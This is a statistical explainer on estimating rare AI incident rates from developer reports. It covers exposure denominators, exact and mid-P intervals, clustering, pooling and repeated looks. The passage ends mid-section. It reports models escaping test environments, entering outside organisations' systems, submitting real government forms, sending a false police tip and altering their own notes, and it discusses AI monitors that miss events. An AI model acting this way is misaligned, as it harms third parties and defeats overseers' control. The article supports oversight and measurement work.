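# Statistical methods for estimating rare AI incident rates from developer reports

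## What AI developers report and how a count becomes a rate

Companies that build large AI models now publish reports of events in which a model caused harm or did something nobody had authorised, and some jurisdictions require them to file such reports. These events are rare, so a report may describe three or four cases among a hundred thousand test runs, or none among several million. Estimating an incident rate means inferring from such a report how often the events happen and stating how far off the estimate could be. Most of the mathematics comes from epidemiologists, insurers and safety engineers, who have long estimated rates from small counts. The data are less familiar, because the company that built the model usually searches for incidents itself and decides what qualifies as one.

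### Two records from 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had left an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began searching its own logs for similar incidents. It published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The search covered 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs (single attempts by a model at a test task) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to the real systems of an outside organisation. The three incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The worst consequence was access to a database holding several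 hundred rows of production data. Anthropic had reached two of the organisations by the time it wrote, and neither had noticed anything.

On 9 September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth incident, which dated from January, earlier than the other three. It came from a batch of transcripts (the logs of runs) that the July search had left out. Anthropic noticed the gap in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. This brought the total to four incidents and seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training environments, subagent logs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. A first scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and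 no other case of similar or worse severity.

That last finding concerns severity, so it does not rule out lesser incidents, and Anthropic soon disclosed incidents of another kind. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that on 9 October the company confirmed several "unintended actions" by models being tested. One model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public US State Department form, and another had sent a false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police.

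In March 2026, OpenAI reported on its internal coding agents. It had used an AI monitor to read the agents' trajectories, the full logs of what each agent saw and did. Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of trajectories. It rated none at the highest severity level and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of which came from deliberate tests. OpenAI counted alerts on a continuous stream of activity, whereas Anthropic counted events that investigators had confirmed after the fact.

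### The channels

Both records were voluntary. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a standing procedure that OpenAI added in September. Any employee may flag a suspected case, and the company aims to publish within six business days if the case is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer. The first six reports appeared on 16 September. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company's disclosure page listed 19 incidents by mid-October, most of them from May or June and most discovered or disclosed months later.

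California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The text of the law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, requires the reporting form to cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident arose from the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to the confidential portal, which members of the public can also use to file reports. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the public will get an annual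 report with anonymised and aggregated information, starting on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported. In April, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gave August 2026 as the month in which the Act's incident-reporting provisions take effect. The United States federal government relied on voluntary arrangements until 9 October 2026, when the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, responded to Anthropic's disclosures by declaring that developers "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". The statement, which Curi and colleagues printed in full, does not define an incident or set a penalty for failing to disclose one. Gaps in the legal thresholds, which keep some incidents out of any count, are a separate subject.

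California has not yet published an official total. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the register of reports owed to the legislature, lists a January due date but no filing. The White House statement sets no schedule for publishing totals. Independent catalogues partly fill the gap. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents took steps clearly against the user's intention, and the OECD runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. These catalogues collect known cases, which are not drawn from a fixed volume of activity.

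### Incident, exposure, rate

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or did something unauthorised, as defined in the report that counts it. Exposure is the amount of activity in which incidents could have occurred, measured in runs, conversations, hours or miles. The incident rate is the expected number of incidents per unit of exposure. The simplest estimate divides the count by the exposure. Anthropic's July figures of 3 incidents in 141,006 runs give a rate of about 2.1 per 100,000 runs, or about one in 47,000.

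Each of the three terms leaves room for choice, and the definition of an incident leaves the most. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Anthropic's count at the time was four. The two figures are compatible because Mills's sources counted any step that an outside evaluator would consider problematic, whether or not it succeeded, and some of the cases came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. For example, one of Anthropic's models tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where the task could not be solved any other way. At that rate, a hundred thousand runs would produce 1,500 incidents under that definition.

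Federal agencies have started to agree on definitions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes voluntary guidance from October that defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set. The definition does not require harm to an outsider, and it excludes cases where an adversary's instructions were the primary cause. A near-miss is a separate category for events that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A developer that adopted these definitions could see its incident count change even if its models stayed the same.

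Even under a fixed definition, the count depends on the unit. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a single entry in the OECD's monitor, covers all three of Anthropic's July incidents. Counting affected outside systems instead gives a total of 17 or more, because one of the three incidents affected 15.

| Unit | Count, July 2026 | Per 100,000 runs |
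|---|---|---|
| Entry in the OECD monitor | 1 | 0.7 |
| Incident | 3 | 2.1 |
| Organisation whose systems a model entered | 3 | 2.1 |
| Run that took part in an incident | 6 | 4.3 |
| Outside system affected | at least 17 | at least 12 |

Other disclosures can also be counted in more than one unit. The visa applications can be counted as one incident or as 20. One of OpenAI's September reports concerned a model that had inserted improper instructions into its own working notes, and OpenAI identified 27 affected notes. Each unit suits a different question. A regulator interested in victims would count organisations, while an engineer who wants to know how often a model misbehaves would count runs. Comparing counts in different units can mislead.

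The count can also depend on who does the counting. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions this case, but it is not one of Anthropic's four, which all come from evaluations that Anthropic ran with an outside partner.

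### The denominator problem

Santoro, a professor of management, calls the lack of any agreed measure of exposure in most uses of AI the "denominator problem". Driverless cars are the exception, since regulators can see both crashes and miles driven. For deepfakes, there is no register of synthetic media and no agreed unit. Medicine has several possible measures, and Santoro considers three: model outputs, clinical decisions in which a clinician responds to an output, and patient encounters in which an AI system was active. A single hospital stay can involve hundreds of outputs, so the same harms produce a much lower rate per output than per patient encounter.

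Anthropic's disclosures are unusually useful because they contain a denominator, but they contain more than one. Dividing the four incidents by 481 million transcripts gives a rate of one in 120 million. The July figure of one in 47,000 is about 2,600 times higher, though it describes much the same events. The first rate is lower because most of the 481 million transcripts showed no sign of internet access, so an intrusion into an outside system could hardly have happened in them. Transcripts and runs are also different units, since a run that uses subagents may produce several transcripts.

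The July denominator is much closer to real exposure, though it may still include too many runs. All four incidents occurred in evaluations built by one outside partner, and in each a misconfiguration had left internet access open. To estimate how often a model in this position attacks a real target, the natural denominator would be the number of runs with that misconfiguration, which Anthropic's July report does not give. If that number was a tenth of the 141,006, the rate for those runs was ten times higher. A rate per run also counts a long run the same as one that ended in minutes, and Anthropic put the active work in each of the seven runs at between roughly 10 and 34 hours.

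The count and the exposure also have to come from the same set of runs. The fourth incident was found outside the 141,006 runs in the July estimate, so the denominator for four incidents is 141,006 plus the number of runs in the batch that the first search missed.

OpenAI's March figures give the number of trajectories only as "tens of millions", which leaves the rate uncertain. If that means 20 million, 1,000 moderate alerts come to 5 per 100,000 trajectories; if it means 90 million, they come to 1.1. This uncertainty does not come from chance, so more data of the same kind would not reduce it. When a report gives no exposure at all, no rate can be calculated. METR's 44 cases could reflect a dangerous technology in light use or a fairly safe one in very heavy use. A count of zero is also hard to interpret without the number of runs. METR (2026) announced in August that an initial scan of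 its own evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties, but did not say how many runs it covered. At Anthropic's July rate, a scan of 1,000 runs would find no incidents about 98 times in 100, while a scan of 500,000 would find none about once in 40,000.

### Two models of a count

Those last figures rest on a probability model, which is what turns a ratio into an estimate with an error attached. Suppose that each of n runs either contains an incident or does not, that the probability p is the same for every run, and that the outcome of one run has no bearing on any other. The number X of runs with an incident then follows the binomial distribution:

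P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The expected count is np, and the usual estimate of p is k / n.

The Poisson model starts from exposure as a continuous quantity, such as hours or miles, in which any number of incidents can occur. If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate λ over an exposure T, the count has mean μ = λT and

P(X = k) = e^(−μ) × μᵏ / k!

The Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. For rare events, the Poisson and binomial models are practically the same. Le Cam's inequality bounds the difference between the probabilities they give for any outcome by np², where n is the number of runs and p is the probability of an incident in each run. With 141,006 runs and an expected count of three, that bound is less than 0.0001, so the choice between the models is a matter of convenience at this scale.

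Under both models, counts vary a lot by chance. If the true expected count in a batch of Anthropic's size were three, a second batch of the same size would contain no incidents about 5% of the time and six or more about 8% of the time. A developer could therefore report no incidents one year and six the next without having changed anything.

Le Cam's result also applies when the probability of an incident differs between runs. As long as each probability is small and the runs are independent, the total number of incidents is still close to Poisson. The estimated rate is then an average over the mix of models and tasks that the developer happened to run. An average over past models is a poor forecast for the next one, because models can differ widely. When Anthropic rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the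 time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

Dependence between runs is a more serious problem. Four of the six runs in the July report were attempts at the same evaluation and attacked the same target, so they were hardly independent. If clusters of runs arrive independently, as a Poisson process, and each contributes one or more runs, the variance of the total number of runs is estimated by the sum of the squared cluster sizes, which is 16 + 1 + 1 = 18. A plain Poisson model of the six runs would estimate it as 6. Treating the runs as independent therefore understates the variance threefold and the standard error by a factor of about 1.7. Three clusters are too few to determine the size of this correction reliably, but its direction is clear, which is a good reason to analyse incidents rather than runs when assessing the estimate's uncertainty.

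Counting incidents removes only part of the dependence, because all four stemmed from one partner's misconfigured environments. Anthropic believes none of them would have happened if those environments had been closed off from the internet. The Poisson scatter describes how the count might have varied with the misconfiguration in place. It doesn't account for the chance that such a flaw exists at all, which may be the larger uncertainty in the next year's count.

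### What a confidence interval means

A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that, over repeated samples, captures the true value at least a stated share of the time. The procedure's coverage is the share of samples for which the interval actually contains the true value. Suppose the true rate is 2 per 100,000 and a thousand developers each review a new batch of 141,006 runs. The expected count in each batch is 2.8, and about 60 of the developers will find no incidents. Each developer computes a 95% interval from its own count. If the procedure works, at least 950 of the intervals contain 2 per 100,000, and the developers whose intervals miss it have no way to tell. Because counts are whole numbers, a procedure whose coverage never falls below 95% will usually exceed 95%. The formulas for small counts differ mainly in how they handle this excess.

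The 95% is how often the procedure produces an interval that contains the true rate. Any single interval a developer computes either contains the true rate or does not, so the 95% is not the probability that the rate lies in that interval. Assigning such a probability requires a Bayesian analysis, which begins with a prior distribution, an explicit judgement about which rates were plausible before seeing the data.

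An interval's stated coverage also depends on the statistical model behind it being correct. An interval around 3 / 141,006 accounts for random variation in which runs went wrong, but not for incidents that the search overlooked or the definition excluded, and these can put the true rate above the upper limit. The stated coverage applies to a single interval, computed once. Anthropic updated its count within six weeks, and a reader who recomputes the interval after every such update raises the chance that at least one interval misses the true rate.

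### From incidents to reports

Between an incident and a published count stand two further steps: someone has to find the incident, and the developer has to report it. Writing them out gives an identity:

expected reports = exposure × incident rate × detection probability × reporting probability

The detection probability, d, is the chance that the developer finds an incident that occurred. The reporting probability, r, is the chance that an incident the developer has found appears in its reports. If the average number of incidents is Tλ, the expected number of reports is Tλdr. When each incident has the same chances of being found and reported, independently of the others, the number of reports is also a Poisson variable with that mean, so the mathematics of small counts applies unchanged.

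A count with a known exposure determines only the product λdr, where λ is the incident rate, d is the fraction of incidents detected, and r is the fraction of detected incidents reported. The July figure of 2.1 per 100,000 equals the incident rate if Anthropic found and reported every incident. If the search caught half of the incidents, the rate is 4.3, and if only half of those were then reported, it is 8.5. All three rates fit the published count equally well, so choosing between them requires outside evidence on d and r, which refining the interval cannot provide.

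The identity also accounts for Santoro's main example. He argues that if reported harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, reporting may have improved, detection may be better, or deployment may have doubled. These are the four factors on the right-hand side, and doubling any one of them doubles the left-hand side.

The four factors do not account for false alarms, so before entering OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts into the formula, an analyst has to remove those that came from deliberate tests and any others that did not reflect a real incident. Severe incidents are also probably easier to find than mild ones. If so, a single value of d is misleading, and it is safer to apply the formula to each severity level separately and add the results.

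The missed batch of transcripts shows that the boundaries between the factors are partly a bookkeeping choice. One analyst may define exposure as the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched in July, which places the fourth incident outside the exposure and makes it irrelevant to detection. Another may define exposure as every evaluation run with internet access, which makes the fourth incident one that the first search failed to detect. Either definition is sound if the analyst corrects for the missed batch only once. Both will be hard to apply to California's first aggregate report, because the items that the law prescribes for the reporting form include nothing about exposure.

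## Confidence intervals for a handful of incidents

Anthropic's July count gives a rate of 2.1 incidents per 100,000 runs, but with only three incidents, chance alone could easily have halved or doubled that figure. The interval that most textbooks teach performs badly on counts this small. Better formulas have existed since the 1930s and can be calculated in a spreadsheet. They still assume that incidents happen independently, which is a bigger problem for AI incidents than the choice of formula.

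### Why the textbook interval fails

The textbook 95% interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With k incidents in n runs and p̂ = k / n, that is

p̂ ± 1.96 × √[p̂ (1 − p̂) / n]

For 3 incidents in 141,006 runs, the standard error is about 1.2 per 100,000, so the interval runs from −0.3 to 4.5 per 100,000, even though a rate cannot be negative. Replacing the lower limit with zero still leaves an upper limit that is too low. With no incidents, the estimated rate and the standard error are both zero, so the interval has no width. A developer that found no incidents in ten runs could then state with 95% confidence that its incident rate was exactly zero.

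The Wald formula takes both the rate and the standard error from the same small count. When a developer sees few incidents by chance, the estimated rate is too low and the interval is too narrow to reach the true rate. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) reports how often the 95% interval contains the true value. For a true probability of 0.005, this coverage rises to 94.5% as the sample grows to 591, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop comes from samples with a single event, whose upper limit is about 1 + 1.96 = 2.96 expected events. At 592 trials the true expected count passes that limit, so the intervals from all of these samples, about 15% of the total, miss the true rate. Anthropic's count is in the same range. If the expected number of incidents in its batch were three, the Wald interval would contain the true rate only about 80% of the time.

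Many textbooks allow the Wald interval once the expected count, np, is at least 5 or 10. Brown and colleagues show that coverage can still fall to 87.5% or lower with a threshold of 5, and to 92.6% or lower with a threshold of 10. Nobody can check whether np meets the threshold, because p is unknown. Bai and Lam (2023) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* that using the observed count instead is circular, because inferring that np is near 30 from 30 observed events already relies on the kind of approximation in doubt. They also apply the Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits the error of the normal approximation to about 0.47 / √(np) when the variance is known. With an expected count of 3, this limit is 27 percentage points, which is too loose to be much use. Getting it below one point requires an expected count of more than 2,000.

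### Exact intervals from a test

An exact 95% confidence interval contains every rate that neither of two tests rejects. When three incidents have been reported, the first test rejects a rate as too high if the probability of three or fewer incidents at that rate is below 2.5%. The second rejects a rate as too low if the probability of three or more is below 2.5%. Each test rejects the true rate at most 2.5% of the time, so the interval misses it at most 5% of the time, however small the count.

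Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published the binomial version in 1934. Their upper limit is the p that solves P(X ≤ k) = 0.025, and their lower limit solves P(X ≥ k) = 0.025, or is zero if k is zero. F. Garwood published the Poisson version in 1936. Its limits for the expected count μ have a convenient form:

lower limit = ½ χ²(0.025; 2k)

upper limit = ½ χ²(0.975; 2k + 2)

Here χ²(q; d) is the value that a chi-square variable with d degrees of freedom falls below with probability q. Most spreadsheet programs have a function for it.

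The chi-square distribution appears in these limits because it describes the wait for a given incident. Suppose incidents arrive at random, on average one per unit of exposure. Then k or fewer incidents occur within an exposure of μ exactly when incident k + 1 arrives after μ. The wait for that incident is the sum of k + 1 independent exponential waits, and twice this sum follows a chi-square distribution with 2k + 2 degrees of freedom. The probability of k or fewer incidents is therefore the probability that such a variable exceeds 2μ. The upper limit is the value of μ that makes this probability 0.025, and the lower limit is the value at which incident k has a 0.025 probability of arriving within μ.

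For k = 3, the limits are 0.62 and 8.77 expected incidents. Dividing by 141,006 runs gives an interval of 0.44 to 6.2 per 100,000, or between one in 228,000 and one in 16,000, so the data are compatible with rates that differ by a factor of 14. The Clopper–Pearson limits agree to every digit shown.

The same calculation for the six runs that took part in the incidents gives 1.6 to 9.3 per 100,000. The upper bound is only about six times the lower, but the calculation treats the runs as independent, even though four of them attacked the same organisation.

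### Why exact intervals over-cover

Suppose again that the true expected count is three. The exact interval for seven incidents starts at 2.81 and contains three, but the interval for eight starts at 3.45 and misses it. No low count produces a miss, because even the interval for zero incidents extends up to 3.69. The interval therefore misses only when eight or more incidents occur, which has a probability of 1.2%, so its coverage is 98.8%, above the intended 95%. Bai and Lam prove that this happens in general. Counts are whole numbers, so the probabilities of the counts that miss almost never add up to exactly 5%.

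Brown and colleagues call the exact interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless the user needs guaranteed coverage. One alternative, the mid-P interval, uses the same two tests but counts only half the probability of the observed value, so its upper limit solves P(X < k) + ½ P(X = k) = 0.025. The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian. It is the middle 95% of the posterior distribution Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), which results from a Beta(½, ½) prior for p. For rare events, both of its limits are half a chi-square value with 2k + 1 degrees of freedom, midway between the 2k and 2k + 2 of the exact formula. This is why the Jeffreys and mid-P limits nearly coincide. The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of from the estimate.

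| Method | 95% interval for 3 in 141,006, per 100,000 runs | Coverage if the expected count is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | −0.3 to 4.5 | 79.7% |
| Wilson | 0.72 to 6.3 | 96.6% |
| Exact | 0.44 to 6.2 | 98.8% |
| Mid-P | 0.54 to 5.8 | 91.7% |
| Jeffreys | 0.60 to 5.7 | 91.7% |

The coverage of the mid-P and Jeffreys intervals moves above and below 95% as the true rate changes. For example, mid-P coverage is 98.6% at an expected count of 2.5. In a comment published with Brown and colleagues' paper, Alan Agresti and Brent Coull describe the mid-P approach as close to a practical gold standard.

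The Wilson interval does well in the table, and it is one of three that Brown and colleagues recommend, but they judged the methods over the whole range of p from 0 to 1. Near zero, they found that its coverage drops sharply, to 83.8% when the expected count is about 0.18. At that expected count, a single incident produces an interval entirely above the true rate. The worst kinds of AI incident may well have expected counts that low, so the unmodified Wilson interval is a poor choice for them.

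The exact interval seems the best default for supporting a claim that a rate is below some threshold. It guarantees coverage, and its upper limit for Anthropic's data is only 7% above the mid-P limit. The mid-P interval suits a survey of many developers, where average accuracy matters more than the worst case.

### When the count is zero

With no incidents in n independent runs, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

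(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the upper limit is close to 3 / n, which is known as the rule of three. This limit is one-sided, with the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The two-sided exact interval allows 2.5% on each side even when the count is zero, so its upper limit is about 3.69 / n. A report should state which of the two it uses.

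OpenAI's monitor rated none of the tens of millions of trajectories it read at the highest severity level. If it read 10 million, the upper limit on the rate is 3 in 10 million by the rule of three. This limit applies only to events that the monitor would have rated at that level, because a serious event that it missed or rated as moderate would not have been counted. If the monitor recognised only half of such events, the limit on their true rate would be 6 in 10 million.

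### How much exposure a low rate requires

Turned round, the rule gives the exposure that a developer needs to demonstrate a low rate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below a target, the developer needs about 3 divided by the target in runs without an incident. Each incident raises the requirement:

| Incidents observed | Runs needed to show a rate below 1 per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 |
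| 1 | 474,000 |
| 2 | 630,000 |
| 3 | 775,000 |

These figures assume that the developer fixed the number of runs in advance. If the developer extends a test because an incident occurred, the risk of error rises and the analysis needs the methods for repeated updating.

A developer that meets the target can still fail the test. If the true rate is half the target, 300,000 runs will have no incidents only 22% of the time. Even at a tenth of the target, the developer fails about one time in four. A realistic plan therefore needs either a much larger sample or a model whose true rate is far below the target.

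Measuring a rate precisely takes more data than bounding it. Bai and Lam note that the relative width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of events. Estimating a rate to within 20% requires about 96 incidents, or 4.5 million runs at Anthropic's July rate.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (RAND Corporation, 2016) applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. Road accidents in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars did no worse, a manufacturer would need 275 million miles without a fatality. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

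Aviation engineers had faced the same problem earlier, with targets as low as one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot establish such rates. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years, and a thousand copies running side by side would still need 340 years. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) came to a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In one of their calculations, someone who starts with no view about the failure rate and watches a system run for t hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without a failure.

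Multiplying the failure rates of two redundant programs gives their joint failure rate only if they fail independently. If each fails once in 100,000 hours, independence would mean that both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and that proving their independence to the necessary degree would take as much testing as measuring the joint failure rate directly. A developer relies on the same assumption when it multiplies a model's rate of misbehaviour by its monitor's miss rate.

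AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because their runs are cheap and can happen in parallel. A clean record over 300 million transcripts, fewer than the 481 million that Anthropic scanned, would put the rate below one in 100 million transcripts. Accumulating enough hours is therefore less of an obstacle than making the runs resemble real use and keeping the model the same while the evidence accumulates. The evidence about any one model is weaker than the total of 141,006 runs suggests, because the three July incidents involved three different models and Anthropic's report doesn't break down the runs by model.

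### Incidents that come in clusters

All the intervals so far assume that incidents are independent. The six July runs were not, and their clustering roughly triples the variance. A simple correction treats them as two independent events, each counting as three runs. The exact limits for a count of two are 0.24 and 7.2. Multiplying these limits by three and dividing by the exposure gives an interval of 0.5 to 15 per 100,000 runs, compared with 1.6 to 9.3 without the correction.

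The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October are a more extreme case. According to Curi and colleagues, a single model under test submitted 19 applications in August and one in May. The State Department processed none of them. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load, and the model found and submitted the real one. One fault could therefore produce an application every time the task ran.

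If the 20 applications were independent, the 95% interval for the expected number would be 12 to 31, with an upper limit 2.5 times the lower one. Counting May and August as two events gives 0.24 to 7.2. Counting a single event gives 0.03 to 5.6, with an upper limit 220 times the lower one. The extra applications are strong evidence of how the model behaves once the practice form is missing, but almost no evidence of how often such a fault will occur.

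A count is overdispersed when it varies more than the Poisson model allows. Shared causes produce overdispersion, and so do differences in the rate between settings, which can be enormous. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%, exact interval 10% to 36%) of one evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. In Anthropic's July search, 6 of 141,006 runs took part in an incident, a share almost 5,000 times smaller. The definitions differ, and the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Pooling the two sets would give 15 in 141,049, which doesn't describe the rate in either setting.

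The negative binomial model allows for such differences. It assumes that each batch of runs has its own incident rate, drawn from a gamma distribution, and that the incidents in the batch are Poisson given that rate. For an average count μ and a shape parameter a, the probability of k incidents is

P(X = k) = [Γ(k + a) / (k! Γ(a))] × [a / (a + μ)]ᵃ × [μ / (a + μ)]ᵏ

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The mean is μ and the variance is μ + μ²/a. When a is very large, all batches have nearly the same rate and the model reduces to the Poisson. A small a means that batches differ widely.

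With μ = 3 and a = 1, the variance is 12, compared with 3 under the Poisson model. A batch contains no incidents 25% of the time instead of 5%, and ten or more 5.6% of the time instead of 0.1%. Inverting the same two tests for a single batch with three incidents gives an interval of 0.3 to 112 per 100,000 runs for the average rate across batches. The upper limit is 18 times the Poisson limit because the batch Anthropic searched might have had an unusually low incident rate.

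Analysts can't estimate *a* from one batch. With counts from several batches of similar size, a simple estimate is the squared mean divided by the difference between the variance and the mean. Developers could make this calculation possible by publishing their incidents by month or by type of evaluation, with the exposure for each. Until they do, analysts have to take *a* from comparable data or show results for several values of *a*.

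### Counting by cause

Another remedy is to count causes instead of incidents. All four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents stemmed from one partner's misconfigured evaluations, so they count as one. Anthropic began running cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025. If its searches covered the whole period up to July 2026, it found one cause in about 17 months. The exact interval for the rate then runs from one new cause every three months to one every 56 years.

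This range is discouragingly wide, but it answers the more useful question of how often new faults will appear. Once the developer has repaired a fault, that fault should stop producing incidents. The expected number of incidents is the rate of new faults multiplied by the average number of incidents per fault, and an analyst can estimate the two separately. Finding faults sooner reduces the average number of incidents per fault, even if new faults appear at the same rate.

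But counting incidents by cause requires judgement. Anthropic names several safeguards that might have prevented the July incidents, including validation of internet access, live monitoring of the logs and a more accurate prompt. An analyst could also cite the models' behaviour, since one model stopped when it realised its target was real and another did not. A developer that wants a low count has an incentive to attribute all the incidents to a single root cause.

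Grouping by type of behaviour is easier to check but less informative. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its cases into four categories, one of which covers sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted on real websites. Two cases in that category may have unrelated causes, and one fault may produce cases in several categories. The safest practice is to publish each raw event with a label for its suspected cause, so that others can regroup them.

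### Pooling several developers

A regulator that receives reports from several developers can combine them, which helps most when each developer has few incidents. Adding up the counts and exposures assumes that every developer has the same rate, while analysing each developer alone gives very wide intervals. The gamma-Poisson model is a compromise between these two approaches, and has the same structure as the negative binomial model above, with developers in place of batches.

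Suppose that the developers' rates follow a gamma distribution with shape a and mean a / b. For a developer with k incidents in an exposure of T, the updated distribution of its rate is again a gamma, with shape a + k and mean

(a + k) / (b + T) = w × (k / T) + (1 − w) × (a / b), where w = T / (T + b)

The estimate is a weighted average of the developer's own rate and the average across developers. It works as if each developer had started with *a* incidents in an exposure of *b*. The estimate stays near the average across developers when the developer's exposure *T* is small, and moves towards the developer's own rate as *T* grows. Statisticians call this pull towards the average shrinkage.

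The table below applies the formula to three invented developers, with a = 1 and b = 50,000 runs, so the average rate is 2 per 100,000. All rates are per 100,000 runs.

| Developer | Incidents / runs | Own rate (exact interval) | Pooled estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 / 10,000 | 0 (0 to 37) | 1.7 (0.04 to 6.1) |
| B | 2 / 10,000 | 20 (2.4 to 72) | 5.0 (1.0 to 12) |
| C | 6 / 500,000 | 1.2 (0.44 to 2.6) | 1.3 (0.51 to 2.4) |

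Developer A's estimated rate is no longer zero after so few runs without an incident, and developer C's estimate hardly changes. Adding the counts together instead would give all three developers a rate of 1.5 per 100,000, with an interval of 0.7 to 3.0. That rate mostly reflects C, which has 96% of the exposure.

Pooling can hide an unusually dangerous developer. Developer B's estimate falls from 20 to 5 because of other companies' records. This is a sensible correction if B was unlucky, but if B really is ten times as dangerous as the others, it hides what a regulator most needs to see. The pooled intervals' 95% coverage is also an average over developers whose rates follow the assumed gamma distribution, so the interval for an unusually dangerous developer can miss the true rate far more than 5% of the time. A regulator looking for outliers should keep the separate exact intervals beside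 the pooled ones.

Empirical Bayes estimates a and b from the developers' own counts, using the negative binomial formula. With only three or four developers, these estimates are poor, and treating them as known makes the pooled intervals too narrow. A full Bayesian analysis gives a and b prior distributions and carries the uncertainty about them through to the results, but with so few developers those priors will strongly influence the results.

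Pooling also requires developers to count the same thing. OpenAI's 1,000 moderate alerts and Anthropic's three confirmed intrusions would produce a very large spread between the two companies, and most of it would come from differences in their definitions rather than in their models.

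## Estimates that stay valid when updated after every report

The intervals so far assume that someone analyses the record once, at a time chosen before seeing the results. But developers revise their counts and publish new reports. A reader who recomputes a 95% interval after each report and acts on the first alarming one will raise false alarms far more than 5% of the time.

### What repeated looks do to the error rate

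Medical statisticians met this problem in clinical trials, where doctors check results as patients accumulate and want to stop once one treatment looks better. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how often a test with a 5% error rate gives at least one false positive when repeated as data accumulate. Five looks at the data raise the error rate to about 14%, and ten raise it to about 19%. The table below uses figures from Pocock's *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (1978) for equally spaced looks at normally distributed data. Its last column shows the stricter significance level that each look must use to keep the overall error rate at 5%.

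| Looks | Overall error if each look uses 5% | Level per look for an overall 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 19% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 25% | 0.75% |

Five independent tests would give a false positive 23% of the time. The figure here is lower because each look includes the data from earlier looks. But the false positive rate keeps rising with more looks, reaching 53% after a thousand and eventually approaching 100%.

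Repeated testing also raises the false-positive rate for counts. Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) simulated a fair coin and tested it for bias after every toss. At the 5% level, the tests gave a false positive in about 17% of sequences of up to 50 tosses and 26% of sequences of up to 150.

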